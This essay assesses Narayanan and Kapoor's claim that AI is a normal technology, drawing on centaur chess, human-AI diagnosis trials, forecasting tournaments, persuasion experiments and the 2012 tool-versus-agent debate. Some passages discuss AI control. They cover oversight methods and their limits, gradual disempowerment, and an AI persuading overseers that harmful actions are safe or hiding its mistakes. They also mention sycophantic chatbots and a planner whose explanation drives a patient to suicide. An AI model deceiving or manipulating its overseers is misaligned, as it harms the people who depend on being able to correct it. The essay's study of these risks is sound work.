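Many people treat artificial general intelligence as the point where capability turns into power. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote the AI Snake Oil essay when OpenAI released its o3 model and some commentators, including the economist Tyler Cowen, said that AGI had arrived. Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton School, called o3 a "jagged AGI".

Narayanan and Kapoor contrast AGI with the atomic bomb. The Manhattan Project had a clear milestone because nobody could doubt that the bomb had exploded, and its use changed world politics at once. They expect that a developer could announce AGI without anyone being able to check the claim, and that businesses and governments would have no immediate reason to act differently.

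To show why, they imagine a much more competent version of o3. It would beat every human at chess by downloading and running a chess program, and it might meet some definitions of AGI. But unless its developer retrained it, it would learn nothing lasting from experience, so it would need the same help with an unfamiliar task every time a new user asked.

They sort the definitions of AGI into three kinds and find a fault in each:

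- Some describe AI's effect on the world, as the one in OpenAI's charter does. Narayanan and Kapoor say this describes the state of the world more than the AI. For example, a system can't do everything a medical researcher does unless society lets it run large experiments on people, and they think society shouldn't.
- Some describe what goes on inside the system, such as whether it really understands and reasons. Nobody can observe this well, and developers have repeatedly built systems that pass the substitute tests without the understanding.
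- Most describe behaviour, usually scores on benchmarks. Developers can then raise the scores without making the system more useful.

Older definitions had a similar problem. According to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky predicted in 1970 a machine that would read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics. The later "coffee test", often attributed to Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, requires a machine to enter a stranger's home and make coffee. A system could write better code than any programmer and meet neither definition.

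AGI was once actionable in at least one sense, because OpenAI's contract with Microsoft let OpenAI's board declare that the company had reached AGI and then withdraw Microsoft's rights to its technology. According to *Why there is no AGI*, a newsletter post, the companies replaced that clause in April 2026 with a fixed date in 2032. If the post is right, two companies with billions of dollars at stake found a date easier to agree on than a definition, which is good evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor's point.

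But a threshold can matter even if no one notices it at the time. An epidemic takes off once each patient infects more than one other person on average, and doctors usually find out weeks later. The AI Futures Project sees a similar threshold where AI systems speed up AI research enough to sustain the process, and this point need not match any definition of AGI. Narayanan and Kapoor partly agree that such a threshold matters. They write that a developer might reach AGI while still far from self-improving AI, or the reverse, and that self-improvement could cause some sudden effects even if most of the economy changed slowly. They want early-warning systems for self-improvement.

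## Chess and the comparison with people who use AI

Any comparison between a machine and a person depends on which tools the person may use. Narayanan and Kapoor always let the person use AI, and claim that no AI is more intelligent in any useful sense than people acting with its help. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they say people are special because they use tools and can absorb other intelligences into their own. Better AI therefore often makes both the machine and the person more capable.

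Narayanan and Kapoor make an exception for chess, where a person with a computer can hardly do better than play whatever move the computer suggests. They think games like chess mislead people about what AI will do elsewhere.

### From Deep Blue to freestyle chess

In 1985 Garry Kasparov, who became world champion that year, played 32 chess computers at once and beat them all. In 1996 he narrowly beat Deep Blue, an IBM supercomputer, and in 1997 he lost the rematch. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second. Kasparov wrote in 2010 that contests between people and machines had been interesting for only about ten years, because the computers "quickly went from too weak to too strong".

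In León, Spain, in 1998, Kasparov and the Bulgarian grandmaster Veselin Topalov played six games, each with a PC running chess software beside him. Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers a month earlier, but this match ended 3–3. Kasparov said the software caught both players' tactical mistakes, which cancelled his advantage in calculation. Six games are weak evidence, but they suggest that a tool can shrink the difference in performance between two people.

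In 2005 the website Playchess held a "freestyle" tournament, open to any combination of people and computers. Kasparov reports that mixed teams dominated even the strongest machines. Hydra, a supercomputer built for chess, was no match for a strong player with a fairly weak laptop. The winners were two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, who used three ordinary computers and four commercial chess programs. According to ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005), they beat a team of grandmasters 2.5–1.5 in the final.

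The two amateurs were rated 1685 and 1398, and some of their opponents were about 1,000 points stronger. Under the Elo formula, someone rated 1,000 points lower should score 1/(1 + 10^(1000/400)), or about one point in 300 games. So they cannot have won through their own chess skill. Kasparov credits their skill at "coaching" the computers to look very deeply into positions. He concluded that a weak player with a machine and a good process beats a strong player with a machine and a worse process.

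Shoresh (2024) writes in *Modeling the Centaur* that the mixed teams of people and computers from 2005 to 2008, usually called centaurs, outperformed the best people and the best machines of the time. The margin was probably smaller than the famous final suggests. In *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, the computer scientist Kenneth Regan used Stockfish 4, a later and stronger program, to judge 850 freestyle performances and about as many by computers playing alone in the same years. Freestyle teams took 85 of the top 100 places when he ranked performances by how often the moves matched Stockfish's choice, but they did slightly worse than the computers when he ranked by the average size of errors.

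### When the human stopped helping

By 2017 a computer playing alone had won a freestyle tournament, and the best mixed team had finished third. In an interview chess24 (2017) published that spring, Kasparov still thought a good enough human operator could add something. The economist Tyler Cowen wrote in *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (Marginal Revolution, February 2024) that the human's job had mostly been to choose between programs when they disagreed, and that for years the programs had been too strong for this to help. He added that choosing between programs has since become useful again, but a program now does it. Researchers at DeepMind combined up to ten versions of AlphaZero with different strategies, and the combination played better than AlphaZero alone.

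Shoresh found something similar in a simulation. He paired Leela, a program that learned by playing itself, with Maia, a program trained to imitate human moves, and showed that the pair could in principle play better than either alone. He then trained a network to recognise which program was stronger in a given position, and it did this better than a chess expert.

Correspondence chess is the best place to look for a remaining human contribution, because players have days for each move and may use engines. Jon Edwards, an American who won the 32nd world championship, describes in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023) how he used to win by out-researching his opponents. In 2017 he beat the Russian champion with a move that people and engines had both overlooked because it seemed to lose a piece. He writes that engines using neural networks then changed everything. He won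 the world title with only two more wins than losses, and one of the wins came from a clerical error.

The next final ran from 2022 to 2025, and ten players shared the title. Tani's *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (2025) records 126 draws and ten wins, all of which came about because an opponent had died. A year later, Tani reported that 54% of the games in the following final had finished, all in draws.

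These draws do not prove that the players contribute nothing, since every player has an engine and no engine competes alone. Edwards (2023) insists that the best correspondence players do not let the computer choose their moves, because it does not give perfect clarity in every position. But if some players still added much to what their engines found, they would sometimes beat players who added less. Chess also limits what a partner can add, because if perfect play leads to a draw, as most experts believe, an engine that rarely errs leaves almost nothing to improve.

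### Is speed the reason?

Narayanan and Kapoor attribute the result to speed, since chess rewards long chains of fast calculation and people calculate slowly. They think few real-world tasks reward this kind of calculation. Where a task needs superhuman speed, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers build a narrow automatic tool for the fast part and people keep control of the rest. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect AI to far outperform people in relatively few kinds of mental work, and they chose forecasting and persuasion as tests of this prediction.

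This fits Deep Blue better than it fits what came later. When AlphaZero beat Stockfish in 2017, it examined about 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million or so. AlphaZero was still much faster than any person, but it beat a faster calculator because it judged positions better. Kasparov had considered this kind of judgment the human strength, writing in 2010 that evaluating a handful of moves correctly matters more in human decisions than searching ever deeper. Edwards also dates the end of his advantage to the arrival of neural networks.

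A better explanation is that chess lets a program practice easily and without limit and gives it an indisputable score, while driving does not. Narayanan and Kapoor could easily adopt this explanation, since it comes from their own account of why AI develops slowly in the physical world. But it implies that more tasks resemble chess than the explanation based on speed does, because parts of mathematics and programming also allow easy practice and automatic checking, even though they don't depend on reaction time.

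### Three scores

To find out whether people with AI outperform AI, a researcher needs scores for the person alone, the AI alone, and the two together. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026), a survey of chess research, calls it augmentation when the pair beats the person alone, and synergy when the pair also beats the AI alone.

Suppose a doctor and an AI each diagnose the same 100 patients. These figures are invented:

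| Patients | Weaker AI | Stronger AI |
|---|---|---|
| Both are right | 60 | 68 |
| Only the doctor is right | 10 | 2 |
| Only the AI is right | 20 | 27 |
| Both are wrong | 10 | 3 |
| Doctor's score alone | 70 | 70 |
| AI's score alone | 80 | 95 |

The doctor's choice between her answer and the AI's matters only when exactly one of them is right. If she picks the right answer in a share p of those cases, the pair scores 60 + 30p with the weaker AI. To beat the AI's 80, she has to pick correctly in more than two thirds of them. If she chose at random, the pair would score 75, which is better than she does alone but worse than the AI does alone.

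With the stronger AI, the pair scores 68 + 29p, and the doctor needs p above 27/29, or about 93%, for the pair to beat the AI's 95. Even perfect choices would gain only two patients. So as the AI improves, the doctor has to be better at spotting its mistakes, and she has fewer of them to find. In chess, the share of cases where only the person is right has fallen almost to zero. The calculation leaves out the possibility that the doctor and the AI could work out an answer together that neither would have found alone.

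### What trials have found

In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone of MIT published a meta-analysis of 106 experiments that had scored people alone, AI alone and the two working together. On average, pairs beat people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (a unit based on how widely scores vary), which is a fairly large effect. But they did worse by 0.23 than whichever of the two was better alone, so the study found augmentation without synergy. Pairs tended to gain when the person was better than the AI and to lose when the AI was better, probably because someone who is good at a task can also tell when the AI has got it wrong. Pairs also did relatively better at creating content than at making decisions, though few of the experiments tested this. The experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, so most used older kinds of AI than today's chatbots.

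In a trial published in October 2024, Ethan Goh and colleagues gave 50 doctors written cases to diagnose and randomly assigned half of the doctors to use GPT-4 as well as their usual references. Experts graded the doctors' reasoning as well as their final answers. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored about 16 percentage points higher than the doctors who did not have it. The researchers had written careful prompts for GPT-4 when it worked alone, while the doctors had no training in prompting, so some of the gap between GPT-4 alone and the doctors who used it reflects how they used it.

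In 2025, Goh's group reported a better result for doctors working with AI. This time, 92 doctors had to decide what to do next for a patient, a decision that often has no single right answer. Those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher than those without it, and about the same as GPT-4 alone.

People without training did much worse. In a 2025 study by Andrew Bean and colleagues at Oxford, 1,298 members of the British public read descriptions of medical problems and had to say what might be wrong and where to seek help. Language models given the descriptions directly named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than a group using their usual methods. Some of those using the models gave them too little information, and some did not take up a correct suggestion.

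*Effective Generative AI* (2024) describes one exception, a 2022 study by Orfanoudaki and colleagues in which a combination of expert intuition and an algorithm outperformed both the best algorithm and the best experts. The method adds experts' intuitions about particular cases to the algorithm, so the experts don't have to decide when to overrule it.

These trials are weak evidence about late 2026 because the models in them are now old and doctors have had more practice with chatbots. Practice should make people better at deciding when to trust an AI, but newer, better models raise the share of disagreements that people must settle correctly to be useful.

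### Copying the answer

Narayanan and Kapoor can still defend their baseline by arguing that a person who has an AI can always copy its answer, so in principle the pair never has to do worse than the AI. They can add that if the pair does worse, the person has used the tool badly and can learn to use it better.

If copying an AI's answer counts as acting with the help of AI, then no achievement by an AI could count against the claim. An amateur who relays Stockfish's moves plays as well as Stockfish, but we learn nothing about the amateur. The claim is interesting only when the person can tell a good answer from a bad one, which depends on the task. The programmer who had AI translate the Bun toolkit could rely on automatic tests. A doctor with a treatment plan may have to wait months to see whether it worked, and may never know whether another plan would have worked better. Narayanan and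 Kapoor point out in their AI as Normal Technology guide that even an unreliable AI can be very useful for finding errors, and this is true when someone can check each suspected error.

Copying a machine's decisions also takes time. In the "Flash Crash" of 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes, and automated high-frequency trading probably played a part. A trader who approved each order by hand would have done worse than the program because of the delay. Regulators responded with new circuit breakers, rules that halt trading when prices move too far, rather than requiring people to approve trades. Because people set these limits in advance, they did not have to be as fast as the machines to enforce them.

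### Deferring and control

People who hold the superintelligence worldview draw a different lesson from chess. A player who always accepts the engine's move can refuse it, but has no good reason to and loses if he does. An executive or minister whose rivals also follow their AI's advice is in the same position. He keeps his formal authority but no longer decides anything. Jan Kulveit and colleagues made a broad version of this argument in *Gradual Disempowerment*, published in January 2025. They wrote that people could lose influence over their economies and governments step by step as AI replaces their labour, without any AI system trying to seize power. On this view, the joint performance of human and machine is the wrong thing to measure, because the pair can perform superbly while the AI makes all the decisions.

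Narayanan and Kapoor partly agree. They write that if a person must approve every action an AI takes, most of the benefit of automation disappears, and the person either becomes a rubber stamp or loses to a less careful competitor. They regard this kind of review as one extreme, and leaving all safety decisions to the AI as the other. Between them they list methods that engineers already use or are developing:

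- Auditors can test a system before release and at intervals afterwards.
- Monitoring software can alert a person when a system behaves unusually.
- Designers can make actions reversible, or make a system fall back to a safe rule when it fails.
- A system can pass a decision to a person when it is uncertain or the stakes are high.
- Simpler and more reliable AI systems can supervise more capable ones.

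None of these requires the overseer to be better at the task than the AI. Someone who can't judge Stockfish's moves can still see that it is losing, or switch it off. This is a good answer where failure is quick, visible and reversible, but it is weaker where a bad decision looks like a good one for years or the system has a reason to hide its mistakes.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect a growing share of human work to consist of this kind of control, together with specifying what AI systems should do. They write that anyone who has hired an outside firm to build software knows how much of the effort goes into saying exactly what one wants. They also quote the sociologist Karen Levy on truck drivers, who inspect their vehicles twice a day, keep food cold, make repairs, talk to customers and do paperwork. Levy thinks these tasks will be harder to automate than highway driving. Her example is good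 evidence that automating the main task in a job leaves plenty for a person to do, but weaker evidence for a shift towards control, because tasks like repairing a truck don't involve overseeing an AI.

The software company that doubled its output per developer is a closer test. More people reviewed code there, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect, but they reviewed a smaller share of the changes. A forecast about jobs can therefore come true while people check a shrinking share of what AI does. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument only requires people to check the right things, but it is unclear whether the changes that reviewers skipped were the safe ones.

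## Forecasting and persuasion, the two tests the authors chose

Narayanan and Kapoor's Knight First Amendment Institute essay makes two predictions that test whether chess is as exceptional as they think:

- AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, such as elections. They mean teams of people in particular, and especially teams with simple automated tools.
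- AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own self-interest.

Both predictions matter for Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about control, because people would struggle to limit a system that could foresee their moves or talk them into things. Narayanan and Kapoor write that control is much easier if concerns about superhuman persuasion turn out to be unfounded. They admit that the predictions are hard to make precise, because they are not sure how much allowance to make for small human weaknesses, such as a forecaster's poor calibration (events she calls 70% likely might happen only half the time) or a persuader's limited patience.

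### Irreducible error

Narayanan and Kapoor make both predictions because they think much of what happens depends on chance. Even the best possible predictor would therefore make some errors, which they call irreducible, and they think trained people already do almost as well as that predictor would.

Forecasters often measure error with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. Someone who gives an event a 60% chance scores (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16 if it happens and 0.6² = 0.36 if it doesn't. If the event's true probability is p and the forecast is f, the expected score is

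p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

With p = 0.7 and f = 0.6, this comes to 0.21 + 0.01 = 0.22. The forecaster could remove the 0.01 by forecasting 70%, but no forecast can remove the 0.21. Someone who knew nothing and answered 50% would expect a score of 0.25, so the forecast of 60% already achieves three quarters of the possible improvement over that.

Differences this small are hard to detect. A forecaster who always gave the correct 70% would need to answer about 340 questions like this one before her expected lead over the 60% forecaster was twice its standard error.

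The limit in the formula can change, because p depends on what a forecaster could know. Suppose a new poll would show that the event's chance is either 90% or 50%, with equal likelihood. Someone who reads the poll can expect an average score of (0.09 + 0.25)/2 = 0.17. The poll lowers the limit by 0.04, four times as much as the first forecaster could gain by correcting her estimate.

A forecaster might do better than others by finding more information, which AI does quickly. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, describes how the company's agent read Amharic election results from PDFs published by Ethiopia's election board. Some limits would remain however much a forecaster read. Weather forecasts, for example, become no better than chance about 15 days ahead because the atmosphere is chaotic.

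### Where the ceiling is

Scott Alexander and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project accept that some forecasting error is unavoidable, but they doubt here too that the limit is at the human level, and they point out that forecasting has already improved a lot. The psychologist Philip Tetlock began to study it seriously around 1985 and later identified "superforecasters", a small group who did better than anyone before them. Around 2015, the forecasting site Metaculus developed better ways of combining many people's predictions. Alexander and his colleagues suspect that Narayanan and Kapoor would have put the limit at the level of professional pundits in 1980, individual superforecasters in 2010 and teams of superforecasters in 2020. They make the same argument about persuasion, asking whether someone who had only ever seen their own village could have imagined someone as persuasive as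 Ronald Reagan.

They concede that forecasting is a well-chosen example and that there may not be much room left for improvement.

In their AI as Normal Technology guide, Narayanan and Kapoor reply that they never meant forecasting error was fixed for all time. Better polling and better training reduce it, and some of that training may come from research done with AI. As elsewhere, they count such tools as part of human skill. But they deny that forecasting resembles chess, where a machine can win by doing vastly more computation. They think the calculations in forecasting are fairly simple, so a trained team with simple tools can be almost as accurate as possible.

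This answers the history well, since people made each of those advances by finding better methods. But it makes the prediction harder to test, because a human team that may use the best AI available can copy the AI's forecasts. The original wording is stricter because it mentions only simple automated tools, and a frontier language model is not one. A fair test would set AI against a trained team that uses spreadsheets and polling averages. Such teams are becoming rare because leading forecasters already use AI for research.

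### ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with superforecasters on two kinds of question. Dataset questions come from templates applied to records such as share prices or economic statistics. Market questions come from sites where people bet on or predict events, and they more often require judgment about one-off events.

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that it could no longer statistically distinguish several systems from superforecasters. The best system came from Cassi AI, and others came from xAI and Google DeepMind. Cassi's system was the first to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions. On dataset questions, 17 systems ranked above the superforecasters in preliminary results.

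The institute considers this evidence that AI matches the superforecasters, not that it outperforms them. The superforecasters made their predictions in 2024 on different questions, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment that becomes less reliable every year. The institute planned to collect new human forecasts in autumn 2026.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* raises serious objections, although the company sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an obvious interest in the result. The superforecasters in 2024 worked mostly alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although teams that discuss and revise predictions consistently beat individuals. Some "market" questions, such as whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo, need little judgment. The company also notes that GPT-4.5, an older model, gave forecasts that correlated at 0.994 with the market prices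 it had been shown, so a high score may partly reflect copying.

In *The copier line*, Dominus (2026) checked which entrants had beaten those prices. By 11 August, ForecastBench had tested 527 forecasters. Of those with enough resolved market questions, 442 had done worse than the price, and none had beaten it after he adjusted for the number of comparisons. A Cassi system and the superforecaster median came closest. This result is a reason to doubt that Cassi's lead on market questions means much, but we would also expect it if the best people and the best machines were both close to the limit of forecasting accuracy.

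Backtests, in which a model "predicts" events that have already happened, are less reliable still. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of such claims, describes a test on 177 old Metaculus questions in which a language model had a Brier score of 0.0934 and the human crowd 0.0952 (lower is better). But the researchers had statistically adjusted the model's forecasts and not the crowd's, and the model's unadjusted score was 0.0999. A model may also have seen the answer in its training data or in a search result.

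### Teams of people against teams of bots

Metaculus comes closer to the test Narayanan and Kapoor describe. Each tournament compares the combined forecasts of ten professional forecasters with those of ten leading bots. The questions are about the future, and the bots can't see the professionals' answers. A score of zero means the two teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

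| Tournament | Bot team's score against the professionals | Professionals clearly ahead? |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| April–June 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

Human forecasters were far ahead of AI when Narayanan and Kapoor published their prediction, but a year later that lead had almost disappeared. In February, Metaculus (2026) projected that AI would pass its professional forecasters by mid-2027.

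The spring tournament compared the teams on 99 questions. Metaculus found that the professionals did better on 64% of them, but the bots often won by larger margins. The bots did worse on yes-or-no questions (−2.51) and multiple-choice questions (−5.02) and better on numerical questions (+3.47), though only nine questions were multiple-choice and 21 were numerical. Individually, nine of the ten professionals beat every bot in the spring. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that only four did in the summer, and that the summer difference between the teams could easily be chance (p = 0.935).

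The results show that a gap of about 20 points has closed. They don't prove that the teams are equal, because the Brier calculation suggests that 99 questions are too few to settle a contest this close. Good Judgment had cited Metaculus's finding that its professionals led every tournament by a large margin, but that is no longer true.

The bots are mostly language models inside programs that search for news, split up the research and combine several forecasts. Metaculus also builds plain bots by giving each model the same prompt, and none of these reached the top ten in spring 2026. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between a capable model and a useful product. But the Metaculus Cup showed that building the product need not take long.

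### The Metaculus Cup

The Cup is a seasonal contest of about fifty questions, open to people and bots. In spring 2026, humans took the first two places and Preseen's bot came third. Alexander reported in July, in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, that Metaculus forecasters gave a bot only a 15% chance of winning the summer Cup. A bot won it on 5 September, and other bots came second and fifth.

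Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that Jeffrey Liang, a Texan, built the winning bot in less than 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars. It beat bots from four startups that had together raised more than $15 million. The questions included whether an American state or EU country would restrict data centres, how far a hantavirus outbreak would spread and what Brent crude oil would cost.

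One win is weaker evidence than the team tournaments. The entrants were not necessarily the world's best forecasters, luck matters a lot over fifty questions, and having so many bots made it more likely that one would get lucky. The Cup also covers only four months. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI company Mantic, thinks people still forecast better than bots over periods of years, though nobody has had time to test this properly.

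People may also do better than AI on conditional questions, such as how a Democratic election victory would change the chance of a stock market crash. Alexander wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Astral Codex Ten, November 2026) that a test by the Forecasting Research Institute about a year earlier had found AI significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions. The experts he spoke to thought AI was still behind the best superforecasters. Conditional questions are often the ones a government most needs answered, because they concern the effects of its choices.

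### Has AI reached a ceiling or is it passing through?

The forecasting prediction stands for now. AI has caught up with trained people on most ordinary questions, but nobody has shown that it does meaningfully better. In the test closest to the one in the essay, a human team is still slightly ahead. That test also covers business, health and sport as well as geopolitics, while the prediction concerns geopolitics.

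We would also see parity for a while if AI were about to overtake people. Alexander, who disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about most things, wrote in July that he had never found a decisive refutation of their prediction and called it "a great test case". If AI levels off near the best human forecasters, he thinks they may also be right about persuasion and research, at least in the near term. If it keeps improving, he expects it to pass people in other skills too. He thought a year would give a good idea of the answer and two should settle it.

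The word "meaningfully" needs a definition before then. One reasonable standard would be that a bot team clearly beats a professional team, working without AI, on geopolitical questions in three tournaments in a row.

AI forecasters would still matter if they only ever matched human accuracy. A forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while the AI company FutureSearch charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes. A developer at Preseen turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. Alexander attributes such profits partly to speed, since a bot can check hundreds of markets a week for mispriced bets. Narayanan and Kapoor may be right that speed does little to improve the accuracy of a single forecast, but it lets people use many more forecasts.

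Better forecasts change little if nobody acts on them, and this point is closer to Narayanan and Kapoor's main argument. Alexander is also pessimistic about whether people will act on them. Two AI forecasters put the chance of a treaty he supports at 1% and 2.2%. He decided the question was outside what they were good at, and admitted that this looked bad.

### AI against debaters and canvassers

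The best evidence on persuasion comes from four experiments by the University of Oxford, the UK AI Security Institute and others. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiments, in which 6,923 people were the targets of persuasion.

In the first three experiments, each person rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, then discussed it by text for about 14 minutes with a human or an AI, without being told which. They then rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. AI moved opinion by about 13 points more than the control chat did, and it beat every group of human persuaders:

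| Human persuaders | Points by which they moved opinion | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| The top tenth or so from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The 56 debaters, four of them world champions, chose the topics, were paid for about eight hours of research and could win up to £1,000. Forty-three returned for coaching, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. They were slightly more persuasive afterwards, but the gain could have been due to chance. None of the 275 individuals in the first two experiments did better than the AI's average.

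In a fourth experiment, each participant could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a chat. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from a company that had raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. People who talked to the canvassers gave 6.6 pence more than the control group, and people who talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more than the control group.

The AI's main advantage seems to have been speed. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a debater, it was no more persuasive than the coached debaters. They think the AI persuaded people by giving them more facts, because groups that made more checkable claims per conversation were more persuasive. This can't be the whole explanation, because the slowed AI made about 12 such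 claims per conversation and the coached debaters fewer than five, yet the two did equally well.

In text conversations about policy, speed accounted for the entire gap. This result is awkward for Narayanan and Kapoor, who think that few real-world tasks reward speed as chess does.

They could object that the experiment ruled out simple tools that their prediction allows. Nobody could copy and paste, and the human persuaders couldn't type while they waited for a reply. A campaign office would let its staff paste in prepared paragraphs, and several people could work on one conversation. Nobody has tested whether these methods would close the gap. The results also cover only written conversations between strangers, so they don't show how AI would compare with a trusted friend or a salesperson in the room.

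Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was no longer detectable. People who had talked to the AI were no more likely to give from a second bonus.

### Is a donation against self-interest?

Narayanan and Kapoor discounted donation tests in 2025, before this one took place, so their objection was not a reaction to its results. Their essay discusses an earlier evaluation, *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*, in which some people could give up a £20 bonus to charity. They noted that people often give to charity voluntarily, so these tests don't necessarily show whether AI could persuade someone to do something dangerous. The new experiment had only £1 at stake.

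I don't count the donation as an act against self-interest, and Hackenburg and colleagues call it low-stakes. Although donors end up with less money, most people who give to Save the Children want to help children, and a conversation that explains what a donation buys may help them do that. The experiment shows that AI can be much better than professionals at getting people to take a small, generous action.

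The phrase "against their own self-interest" could exclude almost any successful persuasion. A victim of investment fraud sends the money because she believes it will make her rich. If we judge by her beliefs at the time, no persuader gets anyone to act against their interests except through threats or weakness of will. The prediction makes sense only if we judge self-interest by the real consequences, or by what she would think if she knew the facts.

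Researchers could test that version by giving people £50 and a password, telling them they will lose the money if they reveal the password, and having an AI and experienced human fraudsters try to get it out of them by text. Participants would have no charitable reason to give in. They would have to agree in advance to someone trying to deceive them, which would make them more suspicious than real victims, but this would apply to both kinds of persuader.

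The persuasion prediction is too loosely worded to count as failed until someone runs a test like this. The broader claim behind it, that human persuaders are already close to the limit, looks wrong for short written conversations.

The prediction is also narrower than the worry about control. An AI system trying to get its overseers to approve something harmful would not have to persuade them to act against their own interests. It would only have to convince them that the action was safe, which is closer to changing someone's opinion of a policy. In the experiments, people could barely tell when a persuader's claims were false. The correlation between the share of false claims and whether people felt that their partner had lied was only 0.05.

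An overseer has advantages that these participants lacked, such as access to records, time to check and colleagues to ask. The slowed AI also suggests a defence, which is to cap how much an AI may write to the person who authorises its actions. Narayanan and Kapoor would approve of this, because it limits the system from outside without changing its goals. But the cap would take away some of the speed that people use AI for.

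## The 2012 tool AI proposal and whether AI is a tool or an agent

In May 2012 Holden Karnofsky proposed that developers build AI systems that cannot act, and so do not need an overseer. Karnofsky was then co-executive director of GiveWell, which advises donors on charities. Donors kept asking GiveWell to evaluate the Singularity Institute, where Yudkowsky worked and which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012) explained why GiveWell would not recommend the institute.

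The institute wanted to design a "Friendly" utility function, a rule for scoring possible futures so that a superintelligence could pursue the highest-scoring one without harming people. Karnofsky thought any machine built this way would be extraordinarily dangerous. He put the chance of catastrophe above 90% even if 100 highly qualified people had checked the theory, because complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them and learn from the results.

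### A planner that stops before acting

His example of a safer design was Google Maps, which scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. The user can follow the route, change the settings or ignore it. Karnofsky described tools and agents as programs that work in two steps and differ only in the last:

1. Both calculate which action would do best on some measure, given the data they have.
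2. A tool summarises the calculation for its user, including the likely consequences and other good options. An agent carries out the action.

In most software, programmers can separate these steps and so build either version. IBM's Watson answered questions on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but it could as easily have listed its candidate answers with a score for each. Karnofsky argued that a tool has no reason to deceive anyone, because neither step instructs it to bring about a result.

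Some people objected that advanced AI would come from a program rewriting its own code, which would inevitably produce an agent. Karnofsky replied that a tool could go through a fixed number of rounds of improvement and then stop, leaving its developers with a better tool. Others said that a tool would have to act to gather data. He answered that it could print a suggestion for what to collect, and that developers could drop human checks one at a time as each proved unnecessary. Another objection was that someone would build an agent anyway to get ahead of rivals. He replied that such a person would ignore the institute's safety theory too, so the remedy was security against reckless people.

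Yudkowsky replied that the proposal is easy to describe in English but hard to build. A useful planner would have to understand what its user wants, predict the consequences of actions, search for good plans and explain them, and Karnofsky had not said how it would do any of this. No program can check every possible plan, and even proving that any Rubik's Cube can be solved in 20 moves or fewer took about 30 years of mathematics and programming. Yudkowsky concluded that a planner much better than people would have to do original research and write its own code.

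Yudkowsky thought explanation was just as hard. If someone asked Deep Blue why it chose a move, the full answer would be a tree of billions of positions. If a planner proposed a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, people might be unable to check that the protein would fold as predicted. Designers could reward the system for explanations that leave the user with accurate beliefs, but this can also go wrong. In an example he borrowed from a commenter, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The system tells him that he will certainly die soon, and he despairs and takes his own life, which gets rid of the disease at no cost.

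Yudkowsky also denied that most software works like Google Maps. Cars adjust their fuel mixture and trading programs place orders without asking anyone first. People notice the programs that ask for their input and overlook the rest.

Today's AI products support both men on different points. A language model produces text, and a separate program controls what happens to that text. A coding agent such as Claude Code can show the user each command the model proposes and wait for permission, or run the commands without asking. Karnofsky was therefore right that developers can separate planning from acting, at least in this kind of system. Yudkowsky was right that people would often choose the version that acts. He was also right that a system that only talks can mislead, as chatbots that keep agreeing with delusional users have shown.

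### Why tools might turn into agents

The essayist Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that tool AI is unstable even if it works. His economic argument applies Amdahl's law to the people who oversee AI. If a person's approval takes up half the time of each trading decision, even an infinitely fast program can only double the speed of trading. The better the program gets, the more a firm loses by waiting for approval. A trading firm that removes people gains an advantage but loses the chance to catch mistakes quickly. Gwern thinks this helps explain why Knight Capital, an American firm, lost more than $400 million to faulty software in under an hour in 2012.

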